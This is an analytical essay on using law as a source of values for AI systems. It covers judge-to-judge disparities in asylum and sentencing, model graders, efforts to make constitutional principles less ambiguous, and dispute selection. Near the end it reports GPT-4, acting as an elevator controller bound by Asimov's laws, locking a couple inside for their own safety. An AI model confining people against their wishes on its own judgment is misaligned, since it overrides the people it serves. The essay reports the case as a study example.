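If every court used the same model, this variation would disappear from the rulings. Whoever chose the model would settle the disputed question for everyone, perhaps without knowing it. A mistake by the shared model would affect every similar case, not just those before one judge. The rulings could be perfectly consistent and always wrong, like those of Fischman's imaginary court.

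### Graders who agree with each other

Measuring the quality of a model's legal reasoning is harder than counting its rulings. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model received the facts and the relevant national law from each judgment, then wrote an assessment and predicted whether the court had found a violation. In one version it got no advice on method, in another it got an expert's step-by-step description of how the court reasons, and in a third it worked out the steps from the court's official guide.

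GPT-5.4's predictions were barely better than always predicting a violation, which would have been right in 17 of the 22 cases in the main results (77%). With no advice, the model was right in 18 cases, and in each of the other two versions it was right in 17. With so few cases, one extra correct prediction means little. The model also had an advantage over the real court, because it received facts that the judges had already sifted and summarised. It may also have seen some of the judgments in training, since the court published some of them before the model's knowledge cut-off.

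Three senior law students and three other models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then graded the written assessments, which they could compare with the court's own reasoning. Both groups' average scores for thoroughness were highest for assessments written with the expert's advice and lowest for those written with no advice. The students' averages were 4.45 and 3.95 out of 5. Reasoning that was rated more thorough therefore didn't lead to more accurate predictions.

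The model graders agreed with each other more than the students did, but their individual grades matched the students' only weakly. Raina and colleagues conclude that the model graders are reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation. The three models might agree because they all give higher grades for the same superficial features, such as a tidy structure. If so, they might overrate GPT-5.4's analyses, which the researchers describe as structurally complete but shallow. However, the students' disagreements make their grades an imperfect standard, which probably explains some of the weak match.

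### Rewriting principles so that models agree on them

Developers also use models to apply written principles during training. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges which of two responses better follows a principle, such as being "less risky for humanity in the long run". Developers then use those judgments to train another model, so a different reading of the principle can produce a different AI system.

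He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much models disagree about such principles and tried two remedies borrowed from law. They adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and asked five openly available models whether responses in real user conversations complied with each. The five models were unanimous in fewer than half of the conversations for 20 of the principles, and in fewer than 15% for a principle about desiring only humanity's benefit.

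Unanimity is a demanding test. If each of five models independently gave an odd answer 13% of the time, they would disagree in about half of the conversations. He and colleagues therefore also use entropy, a measure of how evenly opinion is split. When twelve readers each answer yes or no, the entropy is 0 if they all agree, about 0.41 if one dissents, and 1 if they split six to six.

The first remedy imitates the canons of interpretation, conventions courts use to read statutes. He and colleagues wrote twelve instructions based on legal methods. One instruction was to read a principle narrowly, much as textualist judges stick to a statute's words, and another was to read it broadly, in light of its purpose. They then gave all five models the same instruction and tested them on 5,000 conversations. To limit the computing required, they used only the five principles that had caused the most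 disagreement.

The models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no instruction on how to interpret a principle. Many instructions reduced disagreement about a principle against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the one about humanity's benefit. The choice of principles may exaggerate the improvement, because He and colleagues picked those that produced the most disagreement without an instruction. For some of these, almost any change to the prompt might have reduced disagreement.

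The second remedy resembles a government agency clarifying a vague statute. It works as follows:

1. One model judges conversations under all twelve reading instructions, to find conversations where the readings conflict.
2. A smaller model sees three of these conversations and proposes ten new wordings of the principle.
3. The first model applies the new wordings, and the researchers keep the one with the lowest average entropy.
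4. They repeat this for up to ten rounds, and stop when the improvement becomes very small.

He and colleagues also trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for agreement between the readings and another for changing few characters. They tested the results of both approaches on 5,000 conversations that they hadn't used to write the revisions. The best revisions greatly reduced disagreement:

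| A response must originally... | After revision, it must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
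| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

For the fourth principle, the original figure is about what we would see if one of the twelve readings differed from the rest in every conversation. The revised figure is what we would see if this happened in only 8% of conversations and all twelve readings agreed in the others.

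Seven people checked whether the revisions had changed the principles' meaning, and for these five, most saw no substantial shift. But the first revised principle seems easier to satisfy. A pasta recipe neither promotes nor opposes torture, so it satisfies the new wording but arguably breaches the old one. Much of the original disagreement may have been about ordinary conversations like this one, where the principle was hardly relevant. If so, the revision fixed a drafting problem but did little to settle hard cases about cruelty.

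He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that models follow a rule as its author intended. All twelve readings in the second test came from one model, so the low entropy isn't evidence that different models would agree on the new wording. Developers could check for such agreement by giving the revised principles to the five models from the first test.

### Measurable uncertainty and objective interpretation

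Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, are more optimistic about using models in court. They argue that a court can at least measure a model's uncertainty by asking several models the question in several wordings and counting how often each answer comes up, which nobody can do with a judge's intuition.

They also tested models against a known right answer. They took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, such as what happens if some event occurs, and had laypeople, experienced lawyers and models predict it from the rest of the contract. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice as often as chance, while lawyers were right 59% of the time and models 88%. Different models with different prompts usually gave the same answer. These results are evidence against Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein's objection that no experiment can show whether a model interprets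 a legal text correctly.

The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. A party who negotiated an unusual deal would therefore run a greater risk that the model would supply the usual term instead. The test used only terms the parties had agreed on. Arbel and Hoffman think models could often recover terms the parties would have agreed on but never wrote down, but this is harder to check because nobody knows what those terms would have been.

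Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that models cannot make legal interpretation objective. They respond to a 2024 opinion in which the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom suggested that models might help courts find the ordinary meaning of legal texts. The case concerned whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

Pruss and Allen argue that using a model still requires subjective choices. If a sign bans vehicles from a park, a judge could ask a model what share of the public would call a pushchair a vehicle, or she could measure how similar the model's numerical representations of the two words are. She also has to choose the model and the wording. Pruss and Allen compare this with how judges choose among dictionary definitions. In 2022, for example, a Florida judge struck down a mask mandate on public transport after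 deciding that the ordinary meaning of "sanitation" covered cleaning things but not keeping them clean.

Their deeper objection is that applying a legal term always involves values. The objection would hold even for a model that predicted public opinion perfectly. Most people might call an ambulance a vehicle, but that doesn't settle whether the ban should stop one from reaching an injured child. They also argue that a crowd's understanding of a word wouldn't make a ruling democratic.

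Arbel and Hoffman partly answer the argument about subjective choices by arguing that the judge's choice of model and wording matters less if many of them give the same answer. They also suggest that the parties name a model in the contract, before either knows whom its answer would favour. This works better for contracts than for statutes, because a court interpreting a contract usually wants to know what the two parties intended, and the people bound by a statute can't all agree on a model in advance.

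Measuring one model's uncertainty can also mislead. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disagreed about the breach of contract, but each would have looked almost certain, so a court that repeatedly consulted only one of them would have missed the disagreement. Consulting both would reveal it, but somebody would still have to decide which view of promises the law should take.

### Learning from individual judges

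Some researchers use AI to predict what a particular judge will do. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, collected 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separated. French law lists factors for judges to consider but doesn't specify how to weigh them. The children went to live with their mother in 67% of the rulings and with their father in 22%. In most of the rest, they divided their time between the two homes.

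Zambrano used a language model to extract facts from the rulings. He then trained some prediction models, each on one judge's rulings, and a general model on the rulings of many judges. The best single-judge model reached an F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the general model, which had 20 to 100 times as much training data. (An F1 score combines how many of a model's predictions of an outcome are correct with how many of the cases with that outcome it finds.) Models trained on one judge did not work well for others, which suggests that the judges weighed the facts differently.

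This is weaker evidence of disparity than random assignment provides. The judges sat in different courts, so their cases may have differed. A judge who almost always chooses the mother is easy to predict, even if a colleague would decide her cases the same way. The facts also came from the judges' own written rulings, in which a judge may emphasise whatever supports her decision.

A model trained on one judge's rulings may copy her leniency or severity. A model trained on many judges' rulings, without their names, will tend to average out their individual leanings but keep any bias they share. In some cases it could become more extreme than the average judge. For example, Miami's judges granted 30% of Colombian asylum claims. If little in the case files predicted which claims would succeed, a model's best guess for each would be refusal, and it might refuse nearly all of them.

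General-purpose models also show biases on legal tasks. *LLMs on Trial* found statistically significant biases in 14 of 15 models at a temperature of 0. Procedural details that should be irrelevant, particularly the characteristics of the judge, affected the results slightly more than facts about the case. The models' mistakes were also unevenly distributed. These findings are compatible with the experiment in which the general's character didn't affect GPT-4o's decisions, because that experiment used a single appeal and can't rule out small biases involving other traits.

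It isn't clear how much of this comes from court rulings and how much from the other text the models trained on. *LLMs on Trial* cites research finding that Chinese courts punish defendants with rural household registration more harshly than those with urban registration. A model trained on those rulings could learn to do the same. Removing the registration from the file might not prevent this, because a defendant's address or job could reveal much the same information.

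## Is law as applied too variable to guide AI?

An AI model trained on court rulings can learn a court's prejudices along with its law, and it may also learn differences between judges. This suggests an argument against using law as a source of values for AI:

1. AI systems should take values from law, because law is public and legitimate.
2. Rulings show what the law requires.
3. Rulings depend heavily on which judge hears the case, and perhaps also on irrelevant events.
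4. An AI system that learns from rulings will learn these accidents as if they were law.

If all four premises are true, developers who turn to law for stable public values will get something much more arbitrary. The argument is a reconstruction from premises that different people hold, and nobody seems to have defended all four together.

Kolt and colleagues argue for law's legitimacy on the grounds that companies write the rules for their own AI systems with little public scrutiny, whereas citizens can lobby legislators, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries. The idea that rulings show what the law requires is usually traced to Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in 1897 that law consists of predictions about what courts will do. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues showed how much a ruling can depend on the judge, and Danziger and colleagues are the best-known source for the influence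 of irrelevant events on rulings.

Caputo's comparison of precedent with training data gives the last premise some support. Judges and models both find patterns in past examples and extend them to new cases. Caputo uses the comparison to argue that law and AI alignment can inform each other, but it also implies that a model could extend an accidental pattern as readily as a principled one.

### Legitimate law and actual rulings

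The argument uses "law" in two senses. Kolt and colleagues consider law legitimate because of how democracies make it and because officials must often give reasons for their decisions. These are good grounds for respecting the asylum statute and the precedents that interpret it, but much weaker grounds for respecting the difference between Miami's strictest and most lenient judges. No legislature chose that difference, so a developer who wants legitimate values has no reason to want a model that reproduces it.

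The objection that a statute means little until judges apply it is too strong in Holmes's version, which treats law as a prediction of what courts will do. A judge trying to work out what the law requires can't do so by predicting her own ruling. And if law were simply whatever courts do, courts could never be wrong about it, so Fischman's imaginary court, where both judges decide every case wrongly in the same way, would be impossible.

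Caputo describes how a rule's meaning becomes clearer as judges apply it to varied facts, and Kolt and colleagues count this as one of law's advantages over the short documents that AI companies have traditionally written. For example, someone who read only the words "well-founded fear" wouldn't guess that a 10% chance of persecution may be enough for asylum. That figure comes from a Supreme Court decision, which every immigration judge must follow. By contrast, an immigration judge's refusal of a single claim binds no other judge, and it may show only what she made of the evidence. So the rulings that most clarify the law are mostly not the ones in which researchers have found the widest differences between judges. Appeal judges disagree too, but they usually publish their reasons, and a higher court can settle the question.

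The premise that rulings vary with the judge and with irrelevant events is half right. Differences between judges are large in asylum and sentencing cases, but the better-supported effects of irrelevant events are small by comparison. Whether an AI model would learn either kind of variation depends on how it uses law.

### Four ways an AI system could use law

The simplest approach is to follow legal texts. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a system could obey the rules that would bind a human in its place, whether or not those rules legally apply to software. It wouldn't make fraudulent claims when marketing a product, and it would respect copyright when building a website. Disagreement between judges matters here only where the text leaves a question open. Any judge would call it fraud to invent a clinical trial in order to sell pills, though two judges might disagree about an exaggerated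 slogan. The developer has to choose which country's law the system follows, which areas of law it covers, and whether it reads statutes by their words or their purpose. These choices can greatly change the system's behaviour, but the developer can publish and defend them, unlike the chance assignment of a case to one judge rather than another.

A system could instead predict rulings, as a lawyer does when advising a client. If 60% of the judges in a court would grant a certain claim, and the system doesn't know which judge will hear it, its best guess will be right only 60% of the time. More training can't improve on that without more information about the judge. But a system that has learned how the judges differ can report the 60% chance, which the client would want to know.

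The forecast becomes a problem if the system treats it as a standard for its own conduct. The system might then go ahead with a dubious transaction in a city with lenient judges and refuse the same transaction elsewhere. Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to do more than avoid legal sanctions. They suggest systems might adopt what H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view", which means accepting the law as a standard for one's own behaviour.

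Developers could also train a system on many past rulings, or give it a collection of decided cases to compare new ones with. Kolt and colleagues cite early projects that build these collections for AI alignment. Differences between judges would enter the system directly through these examples, so the argument applies most clearly to this approach.

Finally, a system could borrow the law's methods without its content. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a system that is instructed to "respect privacy" and whose user asks it to identify the person running an anonymous social media account. The system could consider how similar requests were handled before and what the instruction was for, much as a judge interprets a statute. It would not need to know how any court had ruled on privacy. They also propose borrowing the duties that the law imposes on people who act for others. An AI assistant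 that handled someone's money would stay within its authority, avoid conflicts of interest, and ask for clarification when its instructions were unclear.

Differences between asylum judges can't affect the values of a system like this, because it never learns from their rulings. But they do raise a doubt about legal methods, since judges spend their careers using precedent and rules of interpretation and still disagree. The legal realist Karl Llewellyn argued in 1950 that almost every canon of interpretation has an opposing one. If so, a system could use the canons to justify whatever it was going to do anyway. But GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than federal judges did in the war-crimes appeal, so legal methods might constrain some models more than they constrain people.

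### What averaging removes

A model trained on many judges' rulings can average out their individual quirks, but not a bias they share.

In a hypothetical case, the law requires exactly 36 months in prison for an offender, and four judges sentencing him separately give him 26, 36, 48 and 58 months. The average is 42 months, which is closer to the right answer than three of the four sentences. Averaging cancels out the judges' individual deviations from 42, but the result is still six months too long because the court as a whole tends to sentence too harshly.

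More generally, if judges share a bias of *b* months and their independent deviations have a standard deviation of *s*, the expected squared error of an average of *n* sentences is *b*² + *s*²/*n*. The second term shrinks as *n* grows, but the first does not change. With a bias of 6 months and a standard deviation of 12, the typical errors (the square roots of the expected squared errors) are:

| Sentences averaged | Error from noise alone | Error from noise and bias |
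|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 months | 13.4 months |
| 4 | 6.0 months | 8.5 months |
| 16 | 3.0 months | 6.7 months |
| 100 | 1.2 months | 6.1 months |

After a hundred sentences, nearly all the remaining error is bias. A million more from the same court would hardly help.

When a ruling is a yes or a no, pooling judges' decisions can make a bias worse. If 60% of judges would correctly grant a claim, a judge picked at random has a 60% chance of getting it right, and the majority of 25 randomly picked judges has about an 85% chance. But if only 40% of judges would correctly grant it, the majority of 25 gets it right only about 15% of the time. A model that always sides with the majority would therefore be right more often than a single judge where most judges are right, but less often where most are wrong.

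The result can also depend on whether the model averages judges' rulings or their findings on each question. Suppose three judges hear the Colombian woman's asylum claim. One believes her and thinks the danger she describes is serious enough, so would grant asylum. Another believes her but thinks the danger is too slight. The third thinks the danger would be serious enough if her story were true, but doesn't believe it. Two would refuse asylum, yet two believe her and two think the danger she describes is serious enough. A model that learned from the judges' final rulings would refuse asylum, while one that learned from their findings on each question would grant it. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. More data would not resolve it, because the judges' views are already clear and the developer still has to choose which to average.

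Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, used Canadian refugee appeals to estimate how often equally lenient judges disagree. The cases pass through two stages, so he could check the first judge's ruling against the second's. Judges who approved the same share of claimants disagreed about the right decision for 13% of all claimants. Judges' consistency also correlated strongly with lawyers' assessments of their ability in a survey, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from differences in skill. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to average the disagreement away, because mistakes by less able judges may be closer to random noise than sincere differences about what makes a fear well-founded.

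A training set seldom contains several judges' rulings on the same claim, so the model has to pool rulings on similar claims. This works well only if the judge's identity is unrelated to the facts given to the model. Random assignment makes that roughly true within one court, but not across courts. Chinese applicants won asylum far more often in Orlando than in Atlanta, so a model given the city in each file might learn to treat living in Orlando as a reason to grant asylum.

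The average asylum grant rate has also fallen so far in recent years that what a model learned would depend on which years of rulings its developer used.

### Disputes that never reach a judge

Another reply is that judges do often disagree, but court cases are a misleading sample. Most people pay their rent and stop at red lights, and nobody needs a judge to decide whether this is lawful. Even when a dispute arises, the two sides usually settle if they can both see who would win. On this view, judges mainly see the cases where the law is unclear, so we can learn little from their disagreements about how clear the law usually is.

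The classic statement of this idea is Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the model with negligence cases. Each case falls on a line according to how careless the defendant was, and the plaintiff wins every case beyond the legal boundary. Both sides know where the boundary is, but they can only estimate where their case lies, and their estimates contain random errors.

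Say the plaintiff thinks her case lies exactly on the boundary, so she puts her chance of winning at 50%. The defendant's estimate of how careless he was is one standard deviation lower, so he puts her chance at 16%, which is 34 percentage points below hers. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, she would put her chance at about 2% and he would put it at 0.1%. They would disagree just as much about how careless he was, but they would almost agree about her chance of winning.

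In the model, the parties go to trial if the gap between their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning is larger than (*C* − *S*)/*J*, where *C* is the total cost of a trial to both sides, *S* is their total cost of settling, and *J* is the amount at stake. If a trial over $100,000 would cost the two sides $30,000 and a settlement $10,000, they go to trial only when the gap exceeds 20 percentage points. The two sides usually agree about a hopeless case and settle it, so the cases that go to trial are mostly close ones.

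Priest and Klein are best known for predicting that plaintiffs tend to win about half of all trials under certain conditions. Klerman and Lee report that this prediction has only modest empirical support and that most other models of litigation don't imply it. The more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has held up well in theory and evidence. Tried cases could be unrepresentative without being close, but Klerman, Lee and Liu found that close cases are still more likely to reach trial in several newer models where each side has information the other lacks.

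This makes it risky to generalize from courtrooms to the law as a whole. Fischman notes that his measure of inconsistency covers only litigated cases, and he leaves open whether it can be extended to other disputes.

But selection also counts against training AI on rulings. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue in *The Trouble with Cases* that litigation tends to bring forward unusual disputes, so policies made through it rest on a distorted picture of what they regulate. A model that learned about contracts only from lawsuits would encounter very few that both sides performed, and it could treat breach and bad faith as normal. So if selection is strong, developers have more reason to rely on legal texts instead of a database of cases.

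### How many cases are easy?

Judges often say that hard cases are rare, perhaps one in ten, while the theory of settlement implies that most easy cases should settle before they reach an appeal court. Fischman tested these views in a later article with a method that assumes only that reasonable judges should not disagree about an easy case. Under that assumption, whenever judges disagree, either the case was hard or one of them made a clear error.

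For example, if two judges would disagree on 20% of appeals, and each makes a clear error in 1% of all appeals, their errors can explain disagreement in at most 2% of appeals, so at least 18% must be hard cases. Anyone who thinks hard cases are rarer than that has to accept a higher error rate.

Fischman applied the method to two federal appeal courts. In labour and environmental cases in the District of Columbia Circuit, the judges' votes were consistent with 90% of cases being easy and 1% of decisions being clearly wrong. In asylum appeals in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, judges disagreed so much that a large share of the cases must have been hard, or a large share of the decisions clearly wrong, or both.

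The Washington result supports the view that law constrains judges, because it comes from contested appeals and not from everyday life. But it doesn't prove that 90% of those cases were easy, since judges who share an outlook can also agree on a question the law leaves open. The result also weakens the idea that selection leaves the courts with little but hard cases. If most appeals in a field are easy, critics can't dismiss its rulings as unrepresentative hard cases, and defenders can't blame disagreement on the difficulty of the cases. The stability of law seems to vary a great deal between fields, so a single verdict on "law" is probably a mistake.

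### Asylum claims and sentences don't settle

Selection works mainly because the two sides can settle, which asylum applicants and the government can seldom do. A plaintiff with a 30% chance of winning might accept 30% of the money, but the government can't give an applicant 30% of asylum. An applicant with a weak claim often has little to lose by continuing, since the alternative may be deportation. Asylum officers approve many of the strongest claims before a judge sees them, but people who apply only after an arrest skip that stage. Judges therefore hear many claims that are not close, so settlement doesn't explain the enormous gaps between judges well.

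Sentencing doesn't fit the theory either. Nearly all federal defendants plead guilty, which is the criminal version of settling, but a judge still has to choose a sentence for most of them. Easy cases therefore still reach judges, and the judges in the Second Circuit study disagreed widely even about ordinary ones.

Sentencing and asylum rulings also differ from most of law in that they decide what punishment or protection the state should give someone, rather than how ordinary people should behave. This difference helps the defenders of legal alignment. The judges who gave the bank robber such different sentences all agreed that he had broken the law, so they would all give an AI agent the same answer about whether it may take money from a bank.

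The best evidence of disparity between judges mostly concerns facts, remedies and official discretion. It bears much less on whether judges agree about which acts are forbidden. This is reassuring for an AI system that shops, writes code or sends emails, but not for one that a government uses to decide asylum claims or recommend sentences, because that system would face the same questions on which judges disagree.

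### How defenders of legal alignment respond

Kolt and colleagues first answer that instructions in ordinary language are always open to interpretation, including those AI companies write. That is true, but it only shows that law may be no worse than the alternatives. Law could be the best option and still be too unstable for some purposes.

They also say that legal systems have tools for limiting the problem. Courts follow precedent, use canons of interpretation, and apply what Hart called secondary rules, which govern how other rules are made and changed. He et al. give examples from the United States. Federal law overrides conflicting state law. A court can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. Under one canon, if a legislature adopts two provisions at the same time and they truly contradict each other, neither should take effect.

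The evidence on such tools is mixed. Precedent had no detectable effect on federal judges' decisions in the war-crimes appeal, and mandatory sentencing guidelines seem to have narrowed the relative gaps between judges only modestly. Precedent also can't settle questions of fact, such as whether the Colombian woman is telling the truth.

Kolt and colleagues' most important answer is that law should be a lower bound. They propose that an AI system should at least not do what the law clearly forbids, and that developers should add other values on top, since the law is silent on many moral questions and permits a great deal of unkindness. Disagreement between judges does limited damage to this proposal, because a lower bound relies mostly on the clearest cases. For example, a system that stays well clear of fraud doesn't need to know exactly where persuasion becomes fraud.

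Some difficulties with the lower bound, however, have nothing to do with inconsistency. A legal system could enforce slavery or racial discrimination uniformly. Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned AI system must not comply with such laws, but then it needs some standard besides domestic law to recognise them. They suggest international human rights as one possibility. They also worry that an AI system that chooses which laws to obey could erode the rule of law that makes legal alignment attractive. Strict obedience can be a mistake even when the laws are decent. For example, legislators write speed limits expecting that people will sometimes break them to reach a hospital.

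Caputo's essay suggests a different reply, about the step from rulings to what an AI system learns. After its initial training, a model tends to produce whatever continuation its data make most likely, which might include a recipe for anthrax. Alignment is the attempt to make it do better. Caputo compares this to a judge's task when precedent supports several results. On this view, nobody expects past rulings to settle every case, and conflict between them is a sign that the decision-maker needs to bring in values.

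This is a good answer to the claim that a system trained on rulings must reproduce their accidents. But the developer still has to decide whose values the system should use, which law was supposed to settle. Caputo draws partly on Ronald Dworkin, who thought that a judge should look for the principles that best fit and justify the legal system's past decisions as a whole. Those principles would at least come from public materials, and a judge could use them to dismiss some rulings as mistakes, for example if a court had treated two identical applicants differently. But careful readers could find different principles in the same decisions, so judges with different values might disagree as much about the principles as they did about the cases.

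### Law compared with other sources of values

Developers who don't use law to guide AI still have to get its values from somewhere. Kolt and colleagues say the main current methods are training a model on people's ratings of its answers and training it on another model's judgments about whether its answers follow written principles. Both methods, like law, depend on judgment, so researchers can ask how often two judges, two raters or two models would disagree.

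*The Coin Flip Judge?* cites two studies in which human raters had disagreement rates of 19% and 34%. For written principles, He and colleagues report how often five models were unanimous, which can be used to calculate a minimum disagreement rate for pairs of models. When the models split four to one, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, and when they split three to two, 6 do. So if the models are unanimous in fewer than half of the conversations, an average pair must disagree in more than 20% of them.

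| Judgments | Who might disagree | Rate of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York, 2003 (Fischman) | Two judges picked at random | 28.8% to 51.7% |
| Canadian refugee claims (Norris) | Two judges with the same approval rate | 13% |
| Quality of AI answers (two earlier studies) | Two human graders | 19% and 34% |
| 20 of Anthropic's 56 principles (He and colleagues) | Two of five AI models | Over 20% for each |
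| Anthropic's principle about desiring only humanity's benefit (He and colleagues) | Two of five AI models | Over 34% |

These figures are not directly comparable. The New York asylum court is one of the most divided courts studied, whereas He and colleagues used real conversations with a chatbot, many of which were probably mundane. The graders and models also made different kinds of decisions from the judges, and models are not people. But the table does not support the idea that law is uniquely erratic, because on some principles, AI models applying a company's rules disagreed at a rate within the range for New York's judges.

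Even simple principles can produce surprising results. Researchers told GPT-4 that it controlled an elevator and had to obey Asimov's three laws of robotics, which begin by forbidding a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm. In their scenario, a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 decided to lock them in the elevator for their own safety. When the researchers said that some time had passed, it let them out, on the grounds that keeping them there might now do more harm than good. The rules hadn't changed, and neither decision obviously broke them.

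Asking the public for principles doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for an AI model. They submitted more than 1,100 statements, including one that AI should be accepting of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another that it should not be trained on the principles of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). Legislatures can also pass contradictory laws, but courts have settled ways of dealing with them. He et al. argue that vague rules are more dangerous in AI training than in law because training has no comparable institutions to catch a bad interpretation.

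That advantage of law may not last. Companies are already making their documents longer and more like legal codes. OpenAI's guidelines rank instructions in a "chain of command", and Anthropic's revised constitution says more than the original about what to do when values conflict. Developers could also copy appeals, published reasons and collections of precedents without adopting any country's statutes. Borrowing these legal methods would make the contrast between law and its alternatives less clear.

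For now, outsiders can study courts much more easily than AI training. TRAC can publish grant rates for individual immigration judges, but Kolt and colleagues note that many of the leading reward models, which score a system's answers during training, are not public. Two reward models might give conflicting scores to the same answer as often as two judges in Miami disagree about the same refugee, and nobody outside the companies could check.
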